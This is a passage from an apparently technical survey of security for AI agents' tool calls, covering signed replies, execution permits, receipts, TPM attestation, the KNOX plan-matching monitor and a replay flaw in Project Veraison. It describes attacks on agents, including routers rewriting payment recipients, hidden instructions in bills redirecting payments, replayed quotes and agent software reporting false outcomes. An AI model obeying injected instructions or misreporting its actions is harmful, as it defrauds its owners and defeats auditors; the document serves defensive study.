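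*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026), a preprint, distinguishes the request that a gateway authorised, *q*<sub>auth</sub>, from the request that the runtime executes, *q*<sub>exec</sub>. A proof about *q*<sub>auth</sub> is not evidence about *q*<sub>exec</sub>. In the payment example, a plug-in or a retry queue could make the two differ even without an attacker. A delay could also cause the bill to be paid twice, if an approval step held the call overnight and the user paid by hand in the meantime. *CONTINUITY* (2026) assumes an attacker who can cause such problems deliberately, by altering an action after its authorisation, reusing an old permit or reaching the bank by a route that skips the check.

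The conditions a call depends on can also change before it runs, even if the call itself does not. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies agents that read something with one tool call and rely on it in a later one, such as checking a balance and then paying. One of its defences combines the two tools into a single operation so that nothing can happen in between. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), that defence and two others cut the combined rate of such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

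Browser agents have an even shorter gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines web pages that change after an agent chooses a button but before it clicks. A provider's signature over "click here" would still be valid even if clicking there now pays B.

### Three places to check

The verifier can run beside the agent, like the shim that Luo and colleagues built for sign-c. There it has the whole conversation and can check the request hash, but it can't observe what the agent's software does with the call afterwards.

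The tool executor, the program that contacts the bank, could instead do the check, after the parsing, plug-ins and queues. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) puts a broker in this position for coding agents. Any process running under the same user account can connect to the broker, so the broker accepts only requests signed with a key it has enrolled. The agent can attach a reason to its request, which the broker shows to human reviewers but never uses to decide whether to authorise the request.

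A check in the executor works only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent that holds the bank password can bypass the executor. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore makes its authorisation decisions on a different machine from the agent, and a credential broker keeps all secrets off the agent's machine.

The receiving service, here the bank, could also do the check, because it sees the final request and every transfer has to go through it. But to recompute the request hash in sign-c's binding, the bank would need the customer's whole conversation with the model. It would also have to keep track of every provider's keys. Checking a short statement from a verifier the bank already knows would be easier.

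### A permit for one payment

*CONTINUITY* uses such a statement. The verifier issues an execution permit when it admits an action, and the last component before the effect consumes the permit and issues a receipt for the outcome. The permit for the payment might look like this:

```
action digest:  hash of {"args":{"amount":100,"to":"A"},"tool":"transfer"}
permit ID:      p-7c41e09b
expires:        12:05:00
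signed reply:   hash of the provider's binding b
signature:      (verifier's signature over the four fields)
```

The last of the four fields is an addition that connects the permit to sign-c. It would let an auditor who has the permit, the binding and the reply trace the payment back to the model's call, but nobody appears to have tested the permit and sign-c together.

The executor computes a digest of the request it is about to send, *a*<sub>exec</sub>. It must not rely on a digest computed earlier, because the request may have changed since then. Write π for the four fields, σ for the signature, *d* for the action digest, *u* for the permit ID and *U* for the set of IDs already used. The executor contacts the bank only if

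Vrfy(π, σ) = 1, H(*a*<sub>exec</sub>) = *d*, *u* ∉ *U* and the permit has not expired.

| What happens after verification | What the executor finds |
|---|---|
| A plug-in changes the recipient to B | The digest does not match |
| A queue sends the payment twice | The permit ID is already in *U* |
| The call waits until the next day | The permit has expired |
| Someone puts a new ID on a used permit | The signature is invalid |
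| The agent starts again and gets a second signed call to pay A | Nothing wrong |

The danger in the last row arises when, for example, the bank pays A but its confirmation never arrives. The agent reports to the model that the payment failed, the model returns a new call, and the verifier issues a new permit with a new ID. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay. Its remedy is to give the action an identity that doesn't depend on the permit and to limit how many times that action may happen. The executor could then recognise a second payment of 100 to A within the same task, even with an entirely new permit. The user would need a way to raise the limit when A is owed 100 twice.

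The executor also has to keep its record of used IDs across restarts. The broker in *Names Are Not Objects* rejects requests whose timestamp is outside a 30-second window by default. It writes each nonce to disk before accepting the request, and it rejects any request signed before the broker started.

If the executor records the permit ID and crashes before contacting the bank, A gets nothing and a retry fails. If it contacts the bank first and crashes before recording the ID, a retry pays A twice. Recording first is safer for payments. The executor can also send the permit ID to the bank, provided the bank ignores any request whose ID it has already seen.

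### Independent evidence for a declared action

A permit shows that the bank received the call the model wrote, but not that the payment is due. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes collecting that evidence before the action. He compares it to a prescription for a controlled drug, which requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, however good the doctor's reasoning may be. In his design the agent plans freely but cannot carry out certain actions itself. For a payment, the process could go like this:

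1. The agent declares that it wants to pay 100 to A. A program called the hub returns a random intent identifier and a list of the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks the accounting system whether the bill is approved, and the supplier register whether the account belongs to A. Each signs its answer together with the intent identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures against keys it already holds. It also checks that every answer carries the right identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing.
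4. The hub applies a fixed rule, such as "approved, and the account matches". If the rule allows the payment, the hub makes it or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so.
5. The hub adds the decision and the evidence to a log that exposes later changes.

The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it doesn't hold the other systems' keys. It also can't reuse an earlier approval, because that approval has a different intent identifier.

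The identifier protects the payment only if the hub has stored the amount and recipient with it. In Salfeld-Nebgen's main example, an agent wants to release new software, and a testing service signs a statement that the tests passed with 94.2% coverage. The signed fields don't include the version tested. Unless the hub ties the identifier to a particular version, an agent could get approval for one version and release another. Including an action digest in every signed answer would prevent this.

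Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof of concept and two worked examples, but no measurements. He expects the overhead of collecting several signed answers to rule out frequent, routine actions. The hub also can't verify that a signed answer is true, and a fact may change before the answer expires. A short expiry only reduces that risk.

### KNOX and the attested plan

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that compares each of an agent's actions with a plan made in advance. The system is meant for regulators who want to observe an agent before a company releases it. The models and the software that checks their calls run inside enclaves on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

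A planning model reads the user's instruction before the agent has read any outside text. It writes the expected tool calls in order, *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>*n*</sub>, with their arguments. A second model then does the task, reading web pages and files as it goes. Whenever it proposes a call α, a monitor inside the enclave compares α with the next call in the plan, *e<sub>j</sub>*, and runs it only if

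H(α) = H(*e<sub>j</sub>*).

If a bill contains a hidden instruction to pay B, the second model may propose that payment, but the hash won't match. The monitor records every call, verdict and result in a hash chain, so deleting or reordering entries later changes the final hash, which the hardware signs. KNOX also attests each model call with a hash covering the model's weights, input and output. A regulator can therefore trace an executed call back to the model that proposed it.

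Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and simulated versions of 40 services, such as Gmail and GitHub. The monitor blocked every departure from the plan and never blocked a call that matched it. That result is close to inevitable, since the check is a comparison of hashes. Two other results reveal more:

- **Privacy law.** A language model judged whether the agent's disclosures complied with European and American privacy rules. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the models but only 81.8% of those by Gemma-3-12B. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of the permitted ones.
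- **Actions inside a tool.** The monitor sees the call to a tool but not what the tool then does. In a set of 100 cases, it prevented 74% of unauthorised operations alone, and all of them once the operating system also restricted what each tool could do.

All the checks together added at most 0.42% to the models' running time. That excludes the overhead of running the models in enclaves, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

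The exact match limits which tasks KNOX can handle. The planner knows both arguments if the user writes "pay 100 to A", but if the user writes "pay the attached bill", it can't know the amount or the recipient because it hasn't read the bill. The simulated tools returned placeholder answers, so the tests don't show how often real work depends on details the planner hasn't read. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless calls. This matters little in a regulator's test, where the rate of blocked calls is useful information, but a company that relied on the agent to pay its bills would find it much harder to accept.

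Like Aegis, KNOX excludes physical attacks. According to the paper, its guarantees would apply once manufacturers defend against TEE.fail and similar attacks. The hardware attestation covers the list of operations each tool may perform, but it does not directly show that the operating system enforced that list.

### Who should sign the record of an action?

After the payment, the owner may want proof of what the agent did. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets out what a record of each action should establish: which agent took it, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the order of events. Nobody, including the agent's operator, should be able to change any of these details afterwards without a verifier noticing.

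Many projects now produce action receipts, and they differ most in who signs. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys seven of them. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs. In AgentROA, the operator's egress gateway signs. In Pipelock, a mediator signs, which is a separate program that watches the agent's traffic, though the operator currently deploys that too.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a system that checks a proposed action against the agent's permissions, the owner's signed rules and the receiving site's description of what the action does. The strictest of the three verdicts applies. The agent and AgentBound then both sign a receipt that identifies the exact version of each rule, so an auditor can repeat the decision. They sign before the action goes ahead, so a receipt for a payment, for example,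 proves that AgentBound permitted the payment but not that the bank made it.

| Signer | What the signer observes | Who could produce a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | What the agent reports doing | Anyone who controls the agent |
| The operator's gateway | The request as it leaves the operator's network | The operator |
| A mediator | The traffic that passes through it | Whoever runs the mediator |
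| The receiving service | The request it received and the answer it gave | The service |

The operator often has the strongest motive to hide a mistake, and it controls the first two kinds of signer and any mediator it deploys. The bank has its own interests, but it doesn't depend on the operator and it knows what it was asked to do.

### How Sello makes the receiver the witness

Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the receiving service sign. The agent's owner gives it an access token that includes the owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs the token, so the agent can't substitute another key. When the agent presents the token with a payment request, the bank does the following:

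1. It checks the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.
2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the request's contents, a hash of its own answer, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and submits it to a public, append-only log.

The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the bank's signature and decrypts the receipt. If the agent's records name A but the bank received a payment to B, the hash in the receipt won't match the one the owner computes for A. The receipt contains only hashes and doesn't name B, so the owner would have to ask the bank for the details.

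Sello also handles stolen keys more usefully than AIRP, which cancels every seal made with a compromised key. A thief with the bank's key can't backdate a forged receipt's log entry, so Sello rejects receipts logged at or after the revocation time and keeps the earlier ones. Forgeries logged before the revocation time would still pass.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 ms and checking one took 0.28 ms. A receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the action's size. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so these times exclude network delay. A bank could keep the log from delaying the payment by submitting the receipt after it answers the agent.

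Sello cannot reveal an action that produces no receipt. If the agent pays through a service that doesn't take part, the log looks the same as if the agent had done nothing. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would pass every check. The public log that Figuera chose as his reference may not support searches by token hash without extra software. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, which the owner might notice only if another service involved in the same transaction has no matching record.

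Figuera says adoption in 2026 is zero because services have no reason to issue receipts. He suggests that regulators could require them, or payment systems could settle only transactions that have one. He also claims that no other system he surveyed has receivers sign, but he describes one of them, Signet, as letting a tool's server sign response receipts with its own key. That part of Sello may therefore be less unusual than he suggests.

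### Tying the record to the state of the machine

Another approach lets the agent's software write the record and adds evidence about the machine it runs on. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts with an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. If someone has modified the agent's software, it can write a false package and sign it correctly.

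Sokolov therefore uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and keeps a running record of the software a machine loads. Software can't overwrite the chip's registers, only extend them:

*R*<sub>new</sub> = H(*R*<sub>old</sub> || measurement)

The final value depends on everything the machine has loaded and the order it was loaded in. On request, the chip signs a quote that covers its registers and some data supplied by the caller. Sokolov makes that data from the hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce. If someone later changes "paid A" to "paid B" in the package, it will no longer match the quote.

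Sokolov tested this with a TPM emulated in software and a small program in place of a full verifier. The program accepted the genuine quote and detected a changed model measurement, an old quote presented again and a forged outcome. The model measurement was a made-up value, not the hash of a real model. He says the experiment shows that the protocol can work but provides no hardware guarantee.

Even a real chip would not show that the reported outcome is true. The agent's software supplies the hash that the chip signs, so a dishonest program could pay B, report a payment to A and get a valid quote for the false report. The registers reveal such a program only if they cover it and the verifier knows what an honest version looks like.

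### The replay flaw in Project Veraison

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, repeated the experiment with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier for attestations. Veraison accepted a genuine quote and rejected a changed outcome and a damaged signature. But it would also accept an old quote replayed in a new session, because its code checked the signature and the registers without comparing the quote's nonce with the one it had just issued. The result still included the new nonce, so it looked as if the code had compared the two.

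An operator could exploit this by saving one good quote, modifying the machine and presenting the old quote whenever an auditor asked about the machine's current state. Sokolov confirmed the flaw by running one of Veraison's two TPM schemes and found the same omission in the source code of the other. The three schemes he read for other hardware all make the comparison.

Sokolov's fix has two parts: a line that exposes the quote's nonce, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison accepted a quote in the session it was made for and rejected the same quote in another. He reported the flaw on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for replay. A maintainer has approved the change, but according to Sokolov it leaves out the policy that compares the nonces.

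In the Veraison experiment, Sokolov also bound the outcome in a less practical way. He put the outcome's hash in a register and used the caller-supplied data only for the nonce. Veraison compares the registers with a reference value, so that value had to include the expected outcome. An agent that made 100 different payments would need 100 reference values from someone who already knew the correct results. His first arrangement avoids the need for these values, because a verifier can compute the expected data from the package itself.

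### Which records lead back to the provider's reply?

None of the published designs in this table carries a provider's signature through to the executed action.

| Design | What it ties together | Link to a provider's signed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-c's shim | The request and the tool call | Yes, until the shim releases the call |
| Salfeld-Nebgen's hub | A declared action and outside facts | None |
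| KNOX | The instruction, the plan, the model's weights and each call | None; it attests the model directly |
| AgentBound | A proposed action and the rules applied to it | None |
| Sello | The request a service received and its answer | None |
| Action evidence package with a TPM quote | A reported outcome and the state of a machine | None |

KNOX comes closest to a complete chain, but only when the operator runs an open model in its own enclave. It could not show which model OpenAI or Anthropic used to answer a request.

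Existing cryptography could provide the missing links. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub could require a verified provider signature as further evidence. An owner who uses both sign-c and Sello could take the arguments from the signed call, put them in the standard form the bank uses, hash them and compare the result with the hash in the bank's receipt. If the hashes match, the bank received the arguments the model produced. That comparison would not distinguish two identical payments, so the bank should also copy the permit ID into the receipt, which allows optional fields.

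### Why a correctly bound action can still be harmful

Tying the action to the reply does not protect against a bill that contains a hidden instruction to pay B. If the model follows that instruction, the provider's signature, the permit and the bank's receipt will all be valid. They will also be valid if there was no attack and the model misread the account number. The records would not prevent the payment in either case, but they would help an investigator establish that the fault lay with the model or what it had read, rather than with the router or the agent's software.

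*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why stronger signatures would not help. A signature can prove that the holder of a key approved something, but not that a person understood and intended this particular payment, because the link between the person's request and the payment is the model's reasoning, which leaves no cryptographic record. The paper describes two ways to narrow the gap: asking a person before consequential actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

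Rules for particular actions catch some of these errors. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub would refuse to pay B if the supplier register gave a different account for the bill. He acknowledges that it would not stop an agent that pursued a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. Kaul and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks AgentBound defends against. KNOX can block an injected payment because its plan predates the injected text, but if the planner misinterpreted the user's request, KNOX would enforce the mistaken plan just as strictly.

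A system can also sign the user's requirements and send them with the task. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tests this for agents that pass work to one another. Software extracts requirements from the user's request, such as "pay only A, at most 100", and signs them, and a fixed program checks the final action against them. In runs where an attacker had tampered with the requirements, the system refused 97.9% of the time and never completed an action that violated one of the user's requirements. Without the signature, the checking program enforced the attacker's forged requirements. Using a language model as the checker cost about as much, but its violation rate under attack was 20.1 percentage points higher.

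This works only if the software extracts the requirements correctly. *Signed but Not Safe* recommends taking them only from the user's authenticated words, or showing them to the user before signing. An instruction such as "pay the attached bill" names no recipient, so the software would have to take one from the bill, where an attacker may have written it. A person then has to check the account number before the agent pays.

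## Why have the large providers not adopted signed replies?

An auditor needs the provider's signature on a model's call to trace a payment back to it, and no large provider supplies one. Liu and colleagues found the same gap in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, according to a passage Crosley quotes from their full text. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 10 September 2026) examined the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services and found that none of them gives each reply a certificate that an outsider could check.

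Luo and colleagues sent a proof of concept and a proposed fix to the maintainers of new-api and to affected agent makers, including Anthropic, with a 90-day disclosure window. Their preprint reports no reply. The explanations below are therefore mostly inferred from what providers already do and what they would gain or lose by signing replies.

### The cryptography already in model replies

Providers attach cryptographic data to some replies, but only they can check it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The provider often keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so the agent has to send the reasoning back with each request. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that encryption lets the provider give customers the reasoning without letting them read it.

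In Anthropic's interface, each block of reasoning has a field called `signature`. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, the field shows that Claude generated the block, and the company's servers check it when the block is sent back. AWS's *Thinking encryption* adds that the field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Green tested the field and found no actual signature. Changing the encrypted parts caused an error, but he could change everything else. His *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs* says OpenAI's reasoning blocks appear to be similar, although his account of their structure is partly a guess.

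This technique is authenticated encryption, which uses the same secret key to create the data and to check it. The provider cannot publish the key for agents to check replies with, because anyone who had it could also forge replies.

Google's version comes closer to protecting tool calls. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that the encrypted reasoning can accompany the call itself, and that a request to a Gemini 3 model fails if the agent doesn't return it. Ansari counts both Google's and Anthropic's fields as tool-call signing that is available today, with the caveat that neither gives outsiders any proof. For an agent behind a dishonest router, that caveat is decisive:

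1. Gemini returns `transfer(amount=100, to="A")` with a thought signature.
2. The router changes "A" to "B" and leaves the signature alone.
3. The agent cannot check the signature, so it pays B.
4. The agent sends the conversation back with its next request, and the router restores "A".
5. Google checks the signature and finds nothing wrong.

This would work even if the signature covered the recipient, and the money has gone by step 5. Google's rules also leave gaps. In the parallel-call example in Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, only the first call has a signature. The same page allows an exception for calls that Google's model didn't generate. Customers need this exception when they move a conversation over from another model.

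Anthropic has introduced a stricter check for certain accounts and models. Its servers return an error if someone has changed the system prompt, tools or messages before an earlier reasoning block. This resembles request binding, but Anthropic again makes the comparison itself. The check on a reasoning block also doesn't cover a tool call in the same reply, because the call comes after the block. A router that changed the call could avoid the error by sending Anthropic a consistent history from then on.

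OpenAI also signs webhooks, the messages it sends to a customer's server when, for example, a long-running job finishes. It signs them with a secret it shares with the account holder. The message identifies the finished reply but doesn't contain it, so the account holder has to fetch it separately. If an agent uses a router's account, the router holds the secret and fetches the reply.

### Processing time, keys and formats

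Signing replies would take the providers very little computing power. Sign-c's gateway took about 2 ms to sign a reply that the model had taken nearly 18 seconds to write. The load would be modest even for a very large service. OpenRouter reports more than 300 trillion tokens a month, according to Yao and colleagues, which is about 116 million a second. If the average exchange used 10,000 tokens, OpenRouter would handle about 11,600 replies a second, and signing them at sign-c's speed would occupy about 23 processor cores. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, signing would occupy about 230 cores, still a tiny fraction of the hardware that runs the models.

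Protecting the signing key is a more serious problem. Anyone who stole it could forge calls to every agent that trusted the provider, and the provider would need working keys in every data centre that served replies. But providers already manage secret keys at this scale for their reasoning blocks. Ansari notes that Claude's `signature` fields are compatible across Anthropic's service, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

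A provider can replace a reasoning key without telling anyone. The key behind a public signature would be harder to replace, because every customer's verifier would need the new public key. Anthropic would also have to decide whether Amazon and Google could sign replies on its behalf when they run Claude on their own servers.

A provider can sign replies in its own format, but differences between providers' formats become a problem when a router translates the reply. Translation can drop even a field that customers depend on. Dholakia and Jaffer's *v1.63.0* describes a LiteLLM release that restored Claude's signature block to streamed replies and renamed the field from `signature_delta` to `signature` to match Anthropic's format.

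That episode also weakens the argument that providers have to wait for a standard. Anthropic and Google each introduced their own cryptographic field, and LiteLLM changed its software to carry Anthropic's. Agents that use tools with Claude's reasoning switched on have to return the field, so customers would soon complain if a router lost it.

A common standard would still be useful to agents that use several providers. Guan lists what AEX would need before it could become one:

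- a standard way for verifiers to find keys
- a registry of the variants in use
- guidance for gateways and software libraries
- shared test cases for canonicalization, request binding and the boundaries between streamed fragments
- a public verifier and several independent implementations

He considers these engineering and standardisation tasks, not open questions in cryptography. Ansari places certificates for individual replies in a category that means roughly 5 to 10 more years of research, but those certificates would also identify the model's weights and the enclave it ran in. A provider could sign a tool call without identifying either, so the estimate doesn't apply to a design like sign-c.

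### Who would benefit

A better explanation is that the people who most need signatures aren't the provider's direct customers. TLS already protects replies to an agent that connects directly to OpenAI, so a signature would add only evidence for an auditor.

A company that runs its own gateway gains more from signed replies, because an intruder might take the gateway over, but it may feel little urgency because it trusts its own staff and equipment. The customers in most danger are those who buy access from unknown resellers. Luo and colleagues point out that some of them do so to get around regional restrictions. A provider has little commercial reason to make unauthorised resale safer, though no provider is on record as reasoning this way. Xie and colleagues write that customers and router operators cannot assume providers will build anything new for them, so they designed Aegis to need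 nothing from the provider.

Luo and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a provider needs only one key pair and one signature per reply, and that each provider and user are protected as soon as both take part, so they conclude that a single provider or user can adopt sign-c alone. This is true of a provider, which can start signing before anyone checks, but a user has no signature to check until a provider signs. The preprint lists among its limitations that each provider has to be set up once.

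Signing replies would benefit providers. A signature that included the model's name would expose resellers who sell a cheap model as GPT-5. Their customers may now blame OpenAI for the poor answers. Signatures could also clear the provider after an accident. If an agent deletes a company's files and the only signed call in its records is harmless, the fault must have occurred after the reply left the provider's signing server. Without signatures, the company has to rely on the provider's account of what the model wrote.

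Routers can decide whether a provider's signature reaches the agent, though they cannot prevent the provider from signing, and their interests differ. OpenRouter takes about 5% of what its customers spend on models, according to the market-research firm Sacra's *Split LLM Gateway Control Planes*. It also converts providers' replies to a common form, but its fee doesn't depend on changing what a tool call does. A signature as narrow as sign-c's should not interfere with most of that business, if it can remain valid after the conversion.

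Request binding is a bigger threat to routers, because customers could use it to see that a router had added text to their requests. Yao and colleagues explain that routers keep both these additions and how they choose a model private. A reseller that substitutes cheaper models would have the strongest reason to remove signatures altogether.

### What a signature would let others prove

Anyone can use the provider's public key to check a signed reply, so the provider cannot later deny having signed it. This property, called non-repudiation, changes the provider's legal position as well as the agent's security.

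A provider's lawyers might well prefer not to sign replies, because a signed reply could be used as evidence against the provider. If a model gives a patient dangerous advice about a drug, the patient can save the conversation today, but the provider can dispute the copy. A signed reply would show a court the exact words, even if the provider had kept no logs or refused to release them. Nothing public shows that this concern has influenced any provider's decision.

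A signed reply could also mislead readers if a user told the model to repeat a false accusation, then published the signed answer without the instruction. If the signature covered a hash of the request, readers could ask to see the matching request, but many would already have seen the accusation, apparently endorsed by the provider.

Signed replies pose a risk to customers too. If someone stole a private conversation about an illness, a signature over the request and the reply would prove that the conversation was genuine. Sign-c could also prove who took part, because its shim signs each outgoing request with the customer's own key.

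Providers may also worry that signatures would make replies easier to resell. A contract review signed by the provider is worth more than an unsigned copy, because the buyer can be sure that an expensive model wrote it. The first customer could resell it many times, while the provider would be paid once. This could happen with general-purpose documents, or with collections of replies sold as training data, but it is a poor explanation for leaving tool calls unsigned. An order to pay 100 to A has no resale value, and a signature tied to one session and request has no use in another.

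Most of these objections are to signing prose, which sign-c does not sign, so the medical advice and the false accusation would carry no signature. But part of the privacy problem remains, because sign-c signs a hash of the request, and each request repeats the conversation so far. A thief with a full copy of a request could hash it and prove that the provider had received exactly that text. Guan's random nonce would prevent this only if the agent deleted the nonce after checking the reply and the router hadn't kept a copy.

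### The dispute over leaked email

People have had a similar argument about signed email. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Many still had valid DKIM signatures, so anyone could confirm that a particular mail server had signed those exact words.

DKIM's designers wanted to help a receiving server judge new mail, which requires a signature to stay verifiable for days at most. In practice, anyone who keeps a copy of the public key can verify the signature indefinitely. In 2020 Green asked Google to replace its DKIM keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old message with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer prove that a stolen email was real. He argued that permanent proof makes stolen mail more valuable to thieves and blackmailers, and that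 the senders had never asked for that proof.

The counterargument is that the same signatures help reporters confirm documents of public importance and spot forgeries mixed in with a leak. Publishing old keys is also an incomplete remedy, because someone who lodged a copy of the email with a trusted timestamping service before the key was published can still prove that the signature is older than any forgery made with that key.

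A provider could do the same for model replies. An agent usually checks a reply within seconds, so the provider could use a new key every day and publish the old private key a week later.

It could also avoid signatures and use a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a shared secret can compute. For each request, the verifier picks a random number *x* and sends *g<sup>x</sup>*. The provider has a long-term secret *y*, and the verifier has already stored the matching public value *g<sup>y</sup>*. Both sides can then compute

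*k* = H(*g<sup>xy</sup>*) and τ = MAC<sub>*k*</sub>(*b*),

where *b* is the binding from sign-c and τ is the tag. The router sees *g<sup>x</sup>* and *g<sup>y</sup>* but cannot work out *k* from them, so it cannot forge a tag. As with TLS, the agent's owner could have made the tag, so it proves nothing to anyone else. The request hash in *b* is as essential here as it is with a signature.

Each remedy gives up some of the evidence that an auditor would want:

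| Method | Can the agent check a call before it pays? | Can an auditor check the call a year later? | Can a thief prove a stolen conversation genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived signing key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Old private keys published after a week | Yes | Only with a trusted timestamp from before publication | Only with such a timestamp |
| Long-lived key, tool calls only, nonce deleted | Yes | Yes, but not the request behind it | Only the tool calls |
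| Message authentication code | Yes | No | No |

The third row looks like the best compromise for an agent that makes payments, because the owner keeps proof of the model's instructions while the rest of the conversation stays deniable. If non-repudiation were the only obstacle, providers could adopt the fourth method and still protect agents from routers.

### A plan in stages

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that a workable defence has to suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. It therefore combines existing mechanisms into phases, each meant to benefit its adopters immediately. A prototype that works with LiteLLM improved users' privacy, kept the router useful and had what the paper calls acceptable overhead. These results don't show that the later phases would persuade a provider to sign, though privacy is a sensible place to begin because customers want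 it for its own sake.

The designs in earlier sections could follow the same principle. This order is an illustration, not the paper's own list:

| Step | Who has to act | What they gain immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gate and local log | The agent's owner | Protection from crude attacks, and a record for investigators |
| Attested router | The router's operator | A guarantee that competitors cannot match |
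| Signatures on tool calls, for customers who ask | The provider | Audit evidence to offer large companies |
| Refusal of unsigned calls | The agent's maker or owner | Protection from any router that alters calls |

The third step is the weak point because the provider does the work there, but the protection comes only with the fourth step. A router can strip a signature that nobody requires. Luo and colleagues' proposed response header would at least make the third step low-risk, because a provider could begin sending it without breaking anyone's software.

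### How email reached the point of refusing unsigned mail

DKIM became a proposed internet standard in 2007. Its uptake depended heavily on the companies that received mail. In 2008 Gmail began rejecting messages that appeared to come from eBay or PayPal but had no valid signature. This required no internet-wide rule because Gmail knew that both companies had agreed to sign all their mail. DMARC later let any domain owner publish a similar policy.

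Large senders had a reason to follow, since authenticated mail was more likely to reach the inbox. Google reported at the end of 2013 that about three-quarters of the legitimate mail arriving at Gmail had a DKIM signature. Smaller senders were slower. From February 2024 Google and Yahoo required all senders to use SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders to use both, along with DMARC. Google defined a bulk sender as anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. It enforced the rules gradually, with temporary errors first and rejections from April.

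Some providers also make agents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI with Codex, so they could easily imitate the first agreement between Gmail and PayPal. Liu and colleagues tested these two agents and two others, sending 1,000 tool-calling requests through each for every type of attack. Crosley reports that none of the four checked a reply's integrity, and that every call with a simply rewritten command reached the agent in a valid form. Anthropic could sign Claude's tool calls and have Claude Code verify them without consulting any other company.

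Claude Code could not refuse unsigned calls immediately, because Anthropic supports using it with company gateways, and some gateways would lose or break the signature. It could begin with a warning and let each company's administrator decide when to enforce the rule, much as Google moved from errors to rejections.

A regulator could also force providers to sign replies. Ansari estimates that if a regulator required tool-call signing within 6 to 12 months, other providers could adopt Anthropic's or Google's existing method. Only providers can verify signatures made with those methods, so a useful rule would have to require signatures that customers can verify themselves.

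Gmail and Yahoo had their own reason to act, because spam and fraud cost them money and drove users away. When a router alters a payment, the loss usually falls on the agent's owner, who cannot change the provider's software. A payment service that has to refund fraudulent transfers has an incentive more like Gmail's. It could refuse large payments from agents unless a verifier it trusts had checked the provider's signature. Businesses that wanted their agents to pay bills would then have to ask their providers to sign replies.
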